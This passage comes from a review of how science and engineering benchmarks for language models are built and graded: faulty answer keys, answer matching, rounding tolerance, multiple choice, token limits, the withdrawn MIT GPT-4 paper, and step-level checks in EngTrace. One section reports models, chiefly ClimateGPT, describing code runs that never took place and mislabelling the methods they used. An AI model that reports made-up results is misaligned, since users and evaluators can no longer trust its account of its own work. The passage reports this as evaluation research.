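| Approval by three reviewers after a short round of repairs | 420 |

The large drop at the start comes mostly from removing duplicates. The expert review is more informative, because the experts rejected 770 items, 40% of those that had passed every automatic check. Zheng and colleagues also limited the time they spent on repairs, so some of the items lost at the end may have been sound problems with missing data. Even the final set does not fully meet the conditions. One item asks for a proof that certain aerodynamic coefficients stop depending on speed at very high speeds, and a proof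 has no numerical answer.

They also kept an earlier, less clean set of 810 items for comparison. All six models compared scored higher on the clean set, by 1.6 to 6.6 points, and GPT-5.1 rose from fourth place to second. This is weak evidence about the effect of wrong answer keys specifically, because the two sets contain different problems, which may differ in difficulty, and a language model scored the quality of the solutions with an uncertainty of 3 to 5 points.

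Errors also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of the same item. EngiBench takes some of its problems from GSM8K, so it may have inherited some of these mistakes.

Seventeen experts spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking problems for CFE-Bench, about two hours for each problem they kept.

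### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. Its size makes an audit of it useful, even though it is not a coursework benchmark. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts separately judge each item's question, answer and worked solution. Models also attempted every question eight times to help the experts find suspicious items. When an item seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and another group of experts made the final decision.

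Only 668 items passed unchanged. Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 (46%) and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not tell whether those items were valid.

One of the revised items concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often the second model accepts a token if both are the same model. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give the token. Identical models give the same probability, so the answer is exactly 1. The original key said less than 1 because computer chips may round numbers slightly differently in the two roles, but that is a property of the hardware rather than the method.

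Many items had errors only in the worked solution, which a grader normally doesn't use, so correcting them would not usually change scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore also reported results for text-only items whose question or answer had changed. On these, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% after the corrections, compared with a rise from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full text-only set. If the changed items account for the whole gain on the full set, the ratio of the two gains, $9.95/38.04$, implies that they make up about 26% of the full set. The results for most of the other models imply nearly the same share. So roughly a quarter of the text-only items had a fault that could affect a score, and some of the uncertain items may have one too.

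Language models proposed some of the repairs. Experts made the final choice, but the proposals may still have shifted doubtful answer keys towards answers that models tend to give, which could also explain part of the gain.

### Verification by running code

A reference solution can also be a computer program, which anyone can rerun to check the answer key. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* for AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 problems from 13 university textbooks on the atmosphere and air pollution. Solvers must also write a program. The grader runs it and accepts the result if every value is within 5% of the key.

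In one problem, wind blows at $u=4$ m/s along a city $\ell=13$ km long and 7 km wide. Pollution mixes evenly up to a height of $h=1.5$ km. The incoming air already contains $b=10$ micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, and every square metre of the city emits $q=4.5$ micrograms a second. The concentration over the city is

$$c=b+\frac{q\ell}{uh}=10+\frac{4.5\times 13{,}000}{4\times 1{,}500}=19.75$$

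micrograms per cubic metre. A reference program takes the given values as inputs, converts the units and returns this number.

Ran and colleagues first discarded problems that needed a figure or outside data, had several defensible answers, or asked only for a derivation. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote the reference programs from the problem texts without access to the textbook answers, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the problems independently. If the textbook printed an answer, the models' answers had to match it; otherwise, they had to match one another. The team corrected some misprinted textbook answers found through these comparisons, and disagreements among the models revealed problems that the extraction software had damaged.

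A program can return the right number without calculating it, for instance because the number is written into the code. An automatic test therefore looks for suspicious constants and varies each input to see whether the output changes. In the city example, doubling the wind speed should lower the result to about 14.9. Changing the width should make no difference, because a wider city emits more but also has more air flowing through it, so the test would flag even a correct program. It still flags 154 of the 436 final programs, many of them for ordinary physical constants.

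The test therefore only raises suspicions, and an expert decides what to do about them. An expert also worked through the agreed calculation for every problem before setting the answer key, and reread all 436 problems, programs and answers before release.

Ran and colleagues also removed formulas and constants that a solver should know from 169 of the problem statements. This lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on those problems by 1.8 points and Qwen-3.5-9B's, a much smaller model, by 18.5. The amount of information in a problem statement can therefore considerably change the gap between a strong and a weak model.

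Agreement among models is a limited safeguard because they can make the same mistake. On a problem about how the Earth's rotation affects gravity, the correct answer was 0.69%, but 27 of 48 attempts by various models gave exactly half of that and only 8 were right, so a majority vote would have put the wrong answer in the key. Most of the problems in AtmosCoder-Bench have a printed textbook answer, but the rest depend on agreement among models and the expert's check.

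This procedure may also favour the models that took part in it. A problem without a printed answer could enter the benchmark only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved it. With reasoning switched on, these two models then took the top two places, scoring 97.6% and 96.0%. Ran and colleagues disclose this overlap, but their results do not show how much it contributed to the lead.

Conventional numerical programs avoid this problem. TrussTutor-Bench and *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) both use two independent solvers to check their answer keys. EngTrace relies on experts to certify the templates that generate its problems.

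### Failures that a final answer hides

Running the code also let Ran and colleagues compare what models claimed with what their programs did. They confirmed ten responses in which a model reported the results of a run that had never happened. All ten came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate, or from the fairly small Qwen-3.6-27B. In one, ClimateGPT invented a test session in which its program returned 1.5 million. When run, the program returned 0.000005, which was correct, so the response got full marks. The researchers searched only for particular kinds of wording, so there may be more such responses.

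Stronger models sometimes named one method and used another. One problem asks how far downwind people can smell a gas from a chimney, and specifies Turner's coefficients for the spread of the plume. In 23 written answers, the models used Briggs's coefficients instead, and 21 of those answers attributed them to Turner. Most arrived at about 0.47 km, while the reference answer is 0.54 km.

The label is clearly wrong, but the number is harder to judge because Turner published the coefficients as charts, and the answer key uses one of several formulas fitted to them. Ran and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that other published fits give different results, and they exclude the problem from their evidence on the limits of models. So a problem can pass every check described above and still have more than one defensible answer.

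The researchers also changed one condition in each of 67 problems to test whether models notice when a familiar method no longer applies. One original problem gave the heat flow at the ground and asked for a typical speed of the rising air. The changed version gave the average heat flow over a layer in which it falls steadily to zero, so the value at the ground is twice the average. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled the number as an average in its program, but then used it as the value at the ground and got 2.80 m/s instead of 3.53 m/s.

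Each model failed between 3% and 36% of the changed problems whose original version it had solved. The strongest models had the lowest failure rates, but their true rates may be higher, because GPT-5.5 proposed most of the changes and each changed problem entered the set only after a leading model had solved it.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that a share $w$ of the keys is wrong. A solver has accuracy $a$ on the sound items, and on the others it matches the wrong key in a share $b$ of cases. Its score is

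$$s=(1-w)a+wb.$$

If a fraction $w$ of the answer keys are wrong, and no wrong key happens to match a valid answer, a perfect solver scores $1-w$. With 5% wrong keys, it scores 95%.

An audit of AtmosSci-Bench provides real values for this formula. The benchmark has 67 templates, each a program that generates many versions of one problem with different numbers. Ran and colleagues used ten versions of each template, or 670 items, and judged 19 templates defective, so $w=190/670$, or 28%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to calculate its answers, it scored 60.0% on the full set and 78.3% on the sound items, which implies that it matched the key on only about 14% of the defective items.

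With four options to choose from, the same model scored 94.5% on the full set and 96.5% on the sound items. By the same calculation, it picked the expected option on about 89% of the defective items. Ran and colleagues observed that models often calculated a value that wasn't listed and then chose the nearest option. Multiple choice can therefore hide faulty keys as well as reward guessing. The 28% figure may be too high, because they counted some templates as defective when two models gave different answers, and a few of these may just have been hard. For nine of the 19 templates, both models' answers differed from the key.

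Wrong keys can also reverse the order of two good models. In a benchmark of 200 items with 10 wrong keys, model A solves everything correctly and gets credit for 190 items, or 95%. Model B makes four errors on the 190 items with correct keys but matches the wrong key on six of the other ten, either by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key or by memorising the published answers. It gets credit for $186+6=192$ items, or 96%, and ranks above A. As *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out for a language task, a few per cent of wrong labels can decide the order once the leading systems are within a point of each other.

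Faults can also make the gap between models look larger. Ansari and colleagues corrected CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 research-level problems on the physics of materials, repairing 29 problems and dropping one. They used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 53.5% to 85.2%, so GPT-5.6-Sol's lead shrank from 7.5 points to 2. With only about 50 problems, neither lead reliably measures the difference between the models, but the rise in both scores is too large to be chance.

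Wrong answer keys might also explain part of the low scores on CFE-Bench. In the UGPhysics sample, at least 18 of 100 items had a defective question or reference solution. If the same share of CFE-Bench items were defective and models got no credit for them, the highest attainable score would be 82%. The best model, which scored 59.69%, would then have solved about 73% of the sound items and still failed more than a quarter of them.

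## Final-answer summaries and how answers are matched

A correct answer key helps only if the grader can recognise answers that match it. One solver may write the block's closest distance to the wall as $L\sqrt{m/M}$, another may write $L\,(m/M)^{1/2}$, and a third may mention halfway through a paragraph that the block stops at a fraction $\sqrt{m/M}$ of the distance $L$. All three are right, but a program that compared them with the key character by character would accept only the first.

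### From a page of working to a few values

One way around this is to give a model the whole response and the instructor's whole solution and ask whether they agree. Gao and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. A response with many correct steps may look correct despite a wrong final value. The grader may mix up the two texts and credit the solver with an answer that appears only in the reference solution. Fluent, well-organized work can also distract the grader from an algebra error.

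Grading on CFE-Bench compares only the values in the final-answer summary, which can be numbers, formulas or other short answers. A small model, called GPT-mini in the paper, grades the answers in two steps.

In the extraction step, GPT-mini receives the question, the solver's response, and the name, type and description of each entry. It doesn't receive the correct values, so it can't use them to fill gaps in the response. It copies one value per entry from the response and writes "null" where there is none. In the comparison step, it receives each extracted value with the correct one and decides whether they are equivalent. It doesn't receive the solver's working, so a well-written explanation can't influence its decision. The instructions tell it to treat 0.5 as equal to 1/2 and 100 cm as equal to 1 m.

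The extraction instructions tell the model to remove the units from numbers, which can leave the comparison step without the information it needs to convert them. For example, an item might ask for a block's distance as a number, with a key of 0.2, in metres. A solver that answers "20 cm" is right, but the grader then compares 20 with 0.2 and may reject the answer unless it infers from the question that the units differ.

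### How well three ways of matching agree with experts

Gao and colleagues tested their method on Gemini 3 Flash's responses to the 305 text-only problems. Experts marked each response as correct or incorrect, and GPT-mini then graded the same responses in three ways. The counts in the table are fractional, apparently because they average several rounds of grading.

| What the grader compares | Agreement with experts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Change in the score |
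|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with summary | 98.0% | 1.25 | 4.75 | −1.1 points |
| Full response with summary | 96.7% | 8.5 | 1.5 | +2.3 points |
| Full response with full reference solution | 89.7% | 20.5 | 11 | +3.1 points |

The last column follows from the two before it. Each wrongly accepted answer adds one mark and each wrongly rejected answer removes one, so the score changes by

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}-\text{correct answers rejected}}{305}.$$

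Comparing full texts produced 31.5 mistakes, about one response in ten, but the score rose by only 3.1 points because many mistakes cancelled out. An overall score can therefore be nearly right while many individual marks are wrong, which matters to anyone studying the failures.

The errors would not cancel in the same way for a much weaker or stronger model. To estimate this, one needs the true positive rate $T_+$, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the true negative rate $T_-$, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A solver whose true accuracy is $a$ can then expect a score of

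$$s = a\,T_+ + (1-a)(1-T_-).$$

Summary matching accepted 179 of Gemini 3 Flash's responses, so the experts must have accepted about 182 and rejected about 122, if both counts refer to the same responses. This gives $T_+\approx 94\%$ and $T_-\approx 83\%$ for full-text comparison. With those rates, a model that solves 10% of the problems would score about 25%, and one that solves 90% would score about 86%. With summary matching, they would score about 11% and 88%. These estimates assume that the grader is equally reliable for all models, which may not be true, since a weak model's errors are often easier to spot. But they suggest that full-text comparison inflates weak models' scores most and makes the gap between weak and strong models look much smaller than it is.

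Comparing the full response with the summary would give the strong model a score of almost exactly 90%, so this method may be more accurate near the top of the scale. It probably rejects fewer correct answers because nothing is lost in extraction. Summary matching works better where wrong answers are common, as they were on CFE-Bench in February 2026.

### Partly correct answers

When an item has several values in its summary, the benchmark maker must decide what to do with a solver that gets only some of them right. Gao and colleagues report two figures. If item $i$ has $n_i$ values and the solver gets $k_i$ of them right, then

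$$\text{variable accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{k_i}{n_i},\qquad \text{question accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N [k_i=n_i],$$

where the square bracket is 1 if all the values are right and 0 otherwise. Question accuracy can't be the higher of the two, because a partly correct item adds something to variable accuracy and nothing to question accuracy. A solver that gets three values out of four on one item and the only value on another has a variable accuracy of 87.5% and a question accuracy of 50%.

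Gemini 3.1 Pro's variable accuracy was 66.04% and its question accuracy was 59.69%. If it got half the values right, on average, in the problems it partly solved, there were nearly 60 such problems, or about 13% of the benchmark. In most of its failures, then, it got no final value right, although its working may have been partly right.

In EngTrace, Gull and colleagues give half a mark whenever some but not all of the required values are right. *QCBench*, a set of 350 chemistry calculations by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), splits a problem with several answers into separate questions. A solver with three of four values right would get no credit in CFE-Bench's question accuracy, half a mark in EngTrace, and three marks out of four in QCBench. The problem would also count four times as much in QCBench as one with a single answer.

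The table gives question accuracy on CFE-Bench for some of the leading models as of February 2026.

| Model | Text only (305) | With images (144) | All (449) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 64.92% | 48.61% | 59.69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 58.69% | 48.61% | 55.46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 58.03% | 48.61% | 55.01% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.15% | 43.75% | 48.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.79% | 36.81% | 47.66% |
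| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.52% | 45.14% | 47.44% |
| Grok 4 | 47.54% | 29.17% | 41.65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.67% | 9.72% | 16.48% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19 more problems than Gemini 3 Flash, all of them text-only. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B are within six problems of one another overall. A grader that wrongly rejects about five answers in 305 could easily change the order of these three.

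### Tolerance, units and rounding

A solver that rounds halfway through a calculation will rarely get exactly the number in the key, so a grader needs a rule for how close is close enough. Gull and colleagues' rule in EngTrace takes account of the number of digits that the solver wrote. Let $y$ be the correct value, $\hat y$ the solver's value, and $u(x)$ one unit in the last digit shown in $x$, so that $u(19.8)=0.1$. The grader accepts $\hat y$ if

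$$|c\,\hat y-y|\le\max\bigl(0.002\,|y|,\ \min(c\,u(\hat y),\,0.01\,|y|),\ u(y)\bigr)$$

for some factor $c$ from a fixed list of unit conversions, such as metres to millimetres. The permitted error is thus the largest of three amounts: 0.2% of the correct value, one unit in the last digit of the solver's answer (but at most 1% of the correct value), and one unit in the last digit of the key.

The problem about sulphur dioxide over a city from AtmosCoder-Bench had the answer 19.75 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose that a solver answers 19.8. With $c=1$ the error is 0.05. The three amounts are $0.002\times19.75=0.0395$, then 0.1 (which is below the cap of 0.1975), and 0.01. The largest is 0.1, so the rule accepts the answer. Other answers fare differently:

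| Answer | Error | Permitted error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | accepted |
| 19.70 | 0.05 | 0.0395 | rejected |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.1975 | rejected |

Although 19.8 and 19.70 are equally far from the key, 19.8 is correctly rounded, while 19.70 has more digits than its accuracy supports. Rounding correctly to two digits gives 20, which the cap excludes. Without the cap, a solver could get credit for very rough answers by writing few digits.

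The conversion factor allows an answer of 0.01975 milligrams to match, since multiplying by 1,000 gives 19.75. But the formula compares only numbers, so it may also accept an answer that is wrong by a factor of exactly 1,000 because of a unit error, a common mistake in engineering.

AtmosCoder-Bench itself allows an error of 5%, which is enough to accept all three answers in the table. However, no single tolerance separates rounding from real mistakes in every problem. This one would also accept 19.0, an error of 3.8%, which a solver would get by misreading the length of the city as 12 km instead of 13.

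Gull and colleagues validated their rule against experts' verdicts on 300 responses and found 93% agreement. In a later check on the models they ranked, the rule was less reliable when it marked answers incorrect than when it marked them correct. Experts confirmed 160 of the 166 answers marked correct, but only 75 of the 86 marked incorrect.

Xie and colleagues graded the same chemistry answers twice, once with xVerify, a small answer-checking model they describe as strict, and once with a program that allows for rounding. With xVerify, Grok 4 scored 46.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 45.7%. With the program, Grok 4 scored 43.3% and o3 scored 46.8%, so Grok 4 went from leading by 0.4 points to trailing by 3.5.

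Oddly, allowing for rounding lowered a score. A rule that accepts everything the strict grader accepts could not lower it, so the two graders must differ in some other way. Xie and colleagues suggest that the gap is a sign of advanced models correcting themselves. A simpler explanation is that the graders differ in how they find the answer in a response or in which formats they can read. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

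### When two formulas are the same

Graders usually check a solver's formula by subtracting it from the one in the answer key and having a program simplify the difference. If the result is zero, the two formulas are equivalent. Many graders use SymPy, a free Python library for algebra.

Matching can fail even for the block and the puck. A solver may write the answer as $L\sqrt{mM}/M$, which equals $L\sqrt{m/M}$ when $m$ and $M$ are positive. The two formulas differ in sign when both are negative, so a program that does not assume positive masses will not simplify their difference to zero. Another solver may write $L\sqrt{m/(M+m)}$, which is a different formula. For a 100 kg block, a 1 kg puck and a distance of 2 m, it gives 19.9 cm instead of 20 cm, and the exact distance lies between the two. Both formulas are good approximations when the puck is light, but an algebraic test accepts only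 the one in the answer key.

A grader can also substitute numbers for the symbols and compare the results. With the masses above, the wrong answer $Lm/M$ gives 2 cm, so the grader rejects it. With $m=M$, all of these formulas except $L\sqrt{m/(M+m)}$ give $L$, so the grader would accept the wrong answer. Using several random sets of numbers makes such coincidental matches unlikely.

Correct answers to difficult problems can be written in more ways. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 75 graduate-level and early research problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics, for *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*. Each answer is a formula or value, and they revised the questions to remove ambiguity. Their grader tries SymPy first. If this fails or gives no clear result, Claude Opus 5 compares the response with the reference answer and solution.

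SymPy alone accepted 68.0% of the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model from September 2026, but the model scored 100% after the second stage, so the algebraic test had missed 24 correct answers out of 75. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 72.0% to 98.7%. The open model GLM-5 also scored 68.0% at the first stage but reached only 85.3% after the second, so it would have tied with GPT-6.1 Sol under SymPy alone. Liu and colleagues explain that some problems have equivalent answers that are hard to verify by algebra, for example because physicists use different conventions.

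Newer models would probably beat the February scores on CFE-Bench, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below their successors on the quantum field theory problems (78.7% and 85.3%, respectively).

The second stage makes the score depend on another model's judgement. In a sample of 60 responses, three physicists agreed with Opus 5's judgements on 98% and with GPT-5.6's on 92%. The sample is too small to show whether a difference of one or two points between leading models is real.

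Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared programs and model graders more broadly in *VerifyBench*. They collected 2,000 responses to reasoning questions, half of them correct, and had people label each one. They then tested math-verify, a widely used rule-based program, and a range of language models, giving every grader the reference answer.

| Type of answer | math-verify | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-32B |
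|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 83.6% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| Formula | 72.0% | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| Multiple choice | 19.4% | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Other text | 8.6% | 90.0% | 92.6% |

The program's two lowest figures probably reflect answers it could not process at all, with each missing verdict counted as an error. Half of the responses are correct, so a grader that rejected everything would get 50%, and excessive strictness alone cannot explain a score of 8.6%. The program's figures are more meaningful for numbers and formulas, which make up most coursework answers, but they are still well below those of the two models.

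On a second, harder set, however, math-verify was the most accurate grader for both numbers (76.2%) and formulas (83.0%). Yan and colleagues had chosen this set from cases on which five language models disagreed, which puts language models at a disadvantage, and it contains only 88 formulas. Still, math-verify evidently grades some answers correctly that language models get wrong, which is a good reason to combine the two, as Liu and colleagues did.

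### What multiple choice adds

Multiple choice avoids most of these problems because the grader only has to match a letter, but it gives credit for guessing. With four options, a model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score 70% on average. Guessing also adds noise. Forty blind guesses produce ten correct answers on average, but any number from five to fifteen would be unsurprising.

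A solver can often do better than guess blindly. Suppose the options for the block and the puck are $L\sqrt{m/M}$, $Lm/M$, $L\sqrt{M/m}$ and $v_0\sqrt{m/M}$. The last is a speed, not a distance. The third is larger than $L$, but the block must get closer to the wall than where it first hits the puck. A solver can reject both without analysing any collisions, and a guess between the other two is right half the time. The solver that knows 60% of the answers then scores 80%, and the usual correction for guessing, which assumes blind guesses, gives an estimate of 73% instead of 60%.

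On the valid items in AtmosSci-Bench, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro four answer options raised its score from 78.3% to 96.5%. Random guessing on the questions it could not solve would have raised the score only to about 84%. Most of the other 13 points probably came from ruling options out and from choosing the option closest to a slightly wrong result.

### Limits on thinking and missing answers

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and evaluators decide how many to allow. Gao and colleagues limited thinking on CFE-Bench to 16,000 tokens, with no limit on the answer that follows. Liu and colleagues allowed 65,536 tokens in total. Xie and colleagues set a limit of 16,384 but raised it to 65,535 for models known to write at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An equal limit gives every model the same resources but may cut off those that reason at greater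 length. Raising the limit for those models lets them finish, but the comparison then doesn't account for the extra tokens they use.

CFE-Bench's token limit may have affected its results. On the text-only problems, the version of Kimi K2 that thinks before answering solved 39.02%, compared with 19.02% for the ordinary version. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B solved only one problem more than the ordinary one, 100 instead of 99. The thinking version may often have run out of tokens. But the ordinary version was also told to reason step by step, and may already have gained most of the benefit of thinking first. Gao and colleagues do not report how often models reached the limit, so we can't tell whether it affected the scores.

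A response that stops too early usually has no final answer, and most benchmarks score it as zero. In EngTrace, 263 of 24,750 responses (1.1%) had no readable answer. GLM-5.3 produced 99 of these, all of them empty when it reached the output limit. It scored 95.0%, seventh of eleven models, but would score about 99.4% and come first if unreadable responses were excluded for every model. The higher figure is too generous, because a model is most likely to run out of space on the problems that are hardest for it. Gull and colleagues count such responses as failures because they consider answering within the limit part of the task. This is reasonable for someone who needs an answer, but the resulting score is weak evidence of whether GLM-5.3 understands the engineering.

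Format requirements have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues told models to put the final answer in a box. Claude Sonnet 5 found both correct solutions to one problem but got no credit because it did not box them. Among the stronger half of the models, 31.5% of all failures involved a missing box, an unfinished response, or an answer to a slightly different question, such as $m^2$ instead of $m$. As models make fewer physics mistakes, such failures account for a larger share of the points they lose.

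Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before answering. When Gull and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 mini from its default setting to medium effort, its score rose by 11.8 points to 96.9%, which moved it from well behind the leaders to among them. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify what a benchmark tested.

### The perfect score at MIT

A widely publicised result combined several of these problems. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 15 June 2023) described a collection of 4,550 questions from the courses that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology requires for degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). It reported that GPT-3.5 solved a third of the curriculum and that GPT-4, with suitable prompts, solved all 288 questions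 in a test set without images.

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a critique within days. According to Wccftech (2023), a technology news site that summarised it, they found ten questions in the test set that nobody could solve, for instance because information was missing. The highest legitimate score would then be 278 out of 288, or 96.5%. A perfect score meant that GPT-4 had access to some of the answers, the grader had accepted answers it should have rejected, or both.

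The students found that answers had leaked through the prompts. Zhang and colleagues used few-shot prompting, in which the model receives some solved examples before the question. They chose the examples from their own collection that were most similar to the question. In a set of homework and exam questions, the most similar one may be another part of the same problem, or nearly the same problem from another year, and its solution may contain the answer. This contamination does not depend on the training data, because the answer is in the prompt.

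The second flaw was in the grading. GPT-4 graded its own answers with the reference solution in view. If it marked an answer wrong, the program tried again with another kind of prompt, and it stopped once the answer was marked correct. A student in an exam has no such signal. The procedure also gives the grader repeated chances to make a mistake. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$, the chance that it accepts at least one of $r$ wrong answers is

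$$1-(1-f)^r.$$

When GPT-mini compared full texts on CFE-Bench, it accepted about 17% of wrong answers ($f \approx 0.17$). At that rate, a solver that was wrong on all five attempts at a question would still get credit 61% of the time. GPT-4 may have been a better or worse grader in 2023, but any grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers will push the score towards 100% if the program retries only the failures.

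Wccftech also lists code errors that garbled some prompts and led to confused responses that nobody could grade. These errors should have lowered the score, so the perfect score is a further reason to distrust the grading.

Chowdhuri and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the test set without any examples. Of the first 96 answers that they and volunteer experts graded, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. The count was preliminary, and they had not yet double-checked all the marks. The flaws also don't account for the whole gap between 58% and 100%, because well-chosen examples that do not contain the answer can help a model too. But the count gives a much more plausible idea of what GPT-4 could do at the time.

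On 24 June, three of the paper's authors, all MIT professors, said that a colleague had posted it without the consent of many co-authors and despite warnings about problems. They added that "no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree". The paper was withdrawn the same day, with a note that mentions only the lack of permission to release the data.

Models have improved a lot since then. According to Higher Ed Dive, an MIT committee found in August 2026 that AI can "produce credible solutions and provide reasonable responses to almost any written assignment" in the undergraduate curriculum. Credible solutions are already a problem for the committee, which was considering how MIT should change its teaching, but a benchmark also has to establish whether they are correct.

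## Scoring the steps between question and answer

One CFE-Bench item illustrates how a wrong step can leave the final answer intact. Two metal plates, joined by a wire, enclose a slightly conducting material of thickness $s$ that carries electric charge throughout. The charge density $\rho$ fades over time, and the solver must find the current in the wire. Per unit area, the current has two parts, one from charge moving through the material and one from the changing electric field $E$ at the plate:

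$$\frac{i}{A}=\sigma E+\varepsilon\frac{dE}{dt},\qquad E=\frac{\rho s}{2\varepsilon},\qquad \rho=\rho_0e^{-\sigma t/\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants of the material. The two parts cancel, so the current is always zero. A solver that forgets the 2 in the formula for $E$ doubles both parts. They still cancel, and the solver gets full marks.

A model can also use a correct formula and still get no credit, as GPT-4 did when it made an arithmetic error on SciBench's black-body problem.

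A model may also be able to produce the correct answer without working through the problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined solutions that reach a correct answer their working doesn't support. When the researchers had models answer without any working, the correct answer was among the models' top candidates for 83% of these problems. This is partly because some problems are simple or have few possible answers, but the researchers think that memorized training data also contributes. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of responses with at least one unsupported step still ended in the correct answer. In some of these responses the model had relied on outside knowledge, and in others it had corrected itself.

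### How EngTrace checks a derivation

To mark the steps, a grader needs to know what they should contain. Gull and colleagues had engineers write 150 templates for EngTrace, 30 in each of five branches (chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering). Each template draws realistic numbers, calculates the answer, and generates both the question and the reference solution, so every intermediate result is known exactly. The current version, revised in October 2026, uses 15 problems from each template, or 2,250 in total.

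An error in a template would recur in all its versions, so the team checked the templates in three ways. A program first ran each one 500 times and confirmed that every printed calculation was correct. Three language models then reviewed the code and some sample problems, and the team revised the templates the models flagged. Human experts did the third check, and in their first round a majority of them rejected 15 of the 147 templates that had passed the models' review.

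Three experts reviewed each branch. Gull and colleagues had mixed four deliberately damaged templates in with the 30 real ones and told the experts that some were damaged, but not which ones. One damaged template converted kilopascals to pascals with a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and another printed one number 4% too high. Each expert solved one version of every template by hand before seeing the reference solution. Every expert rejected all four damaged templates in their branch. The experts reviewed the real templates in up to six rounds, until all three had approved each one. One of the last objections was to a problem in which organic compounds were compressed at temperatures where they would have decomposed.

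This is unusually strong evidence that the numbers are right, but weaker evidence that the experts would notice an unstated assumption, because every planted error produced a wrong number.

Besides marking the final answer, with a tolerance for rounding, the grader looks for the intermediate results. It counts one as reached if the response contains its value to within 0.5%, allowing for a change of units. If it can't find the value, a language model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, decides whether the response reached the result in some other form. The coverage of a response is

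$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{intermediate results reached}}{\text{intermediate results in the reference solution}}.$$

A separate check recalculates the arithmetic shown in the response. For example, it flags $0.92979^{2/3}=0.95300$ because the correct value is 0.95263. This 0.04% error is too small to make most final answers wrong.

A wrong answer by Qwen3-235B shows the checks at work. The problem gives a formula for the viscosity of a gas,

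$$\mu=\frac{2.6693\times10^{-6}\sqrt{MT}}{\sigma^2\,\Omega},$$

in which $M$ is the molar mass in grams per mole, $T$ the temperature, $\sigma$ the diameter of a molecule in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and $\Omega$ a given correction factor. The correct result is $2.139\times10^{-5}$ pascal-seconds. Qwen3-235B converted the mass to kilograms and the diameter to metres, although the constant in the formula only works with the original units. Its numbers then gave $6.763\times10^{13}$, an absurd viscosity, but it wrote $6.762\times10^{-5}$. The arithmetic check flagged this line.

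The response reached three of the seven intermediate results, for a coverage of 43%. Two of the four it missed are needed only to calculate $\Omega$, which the question already gives, so a flawless response could have skipped them and scored 71%.

### What the steps reveal about eleven models

The table gives the main results, with half marks for partly correct answers.

| Model | Final answer | Coverage | Correct answers with a flagged calculation | Calculations checked per response |
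|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 89.9% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 91.2% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 91.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 89.7% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 88.4% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 88.1% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
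| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 89.2% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 81.2% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

The strongest models score similarly on final answers. Of the ten pairs among the top five, only three differ by more than chance would explain. The models differ much more in how often their calculations are flagged. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are practically tied on final answers, but one in seven of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers contains a flagged calculation, compared with one in 170 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

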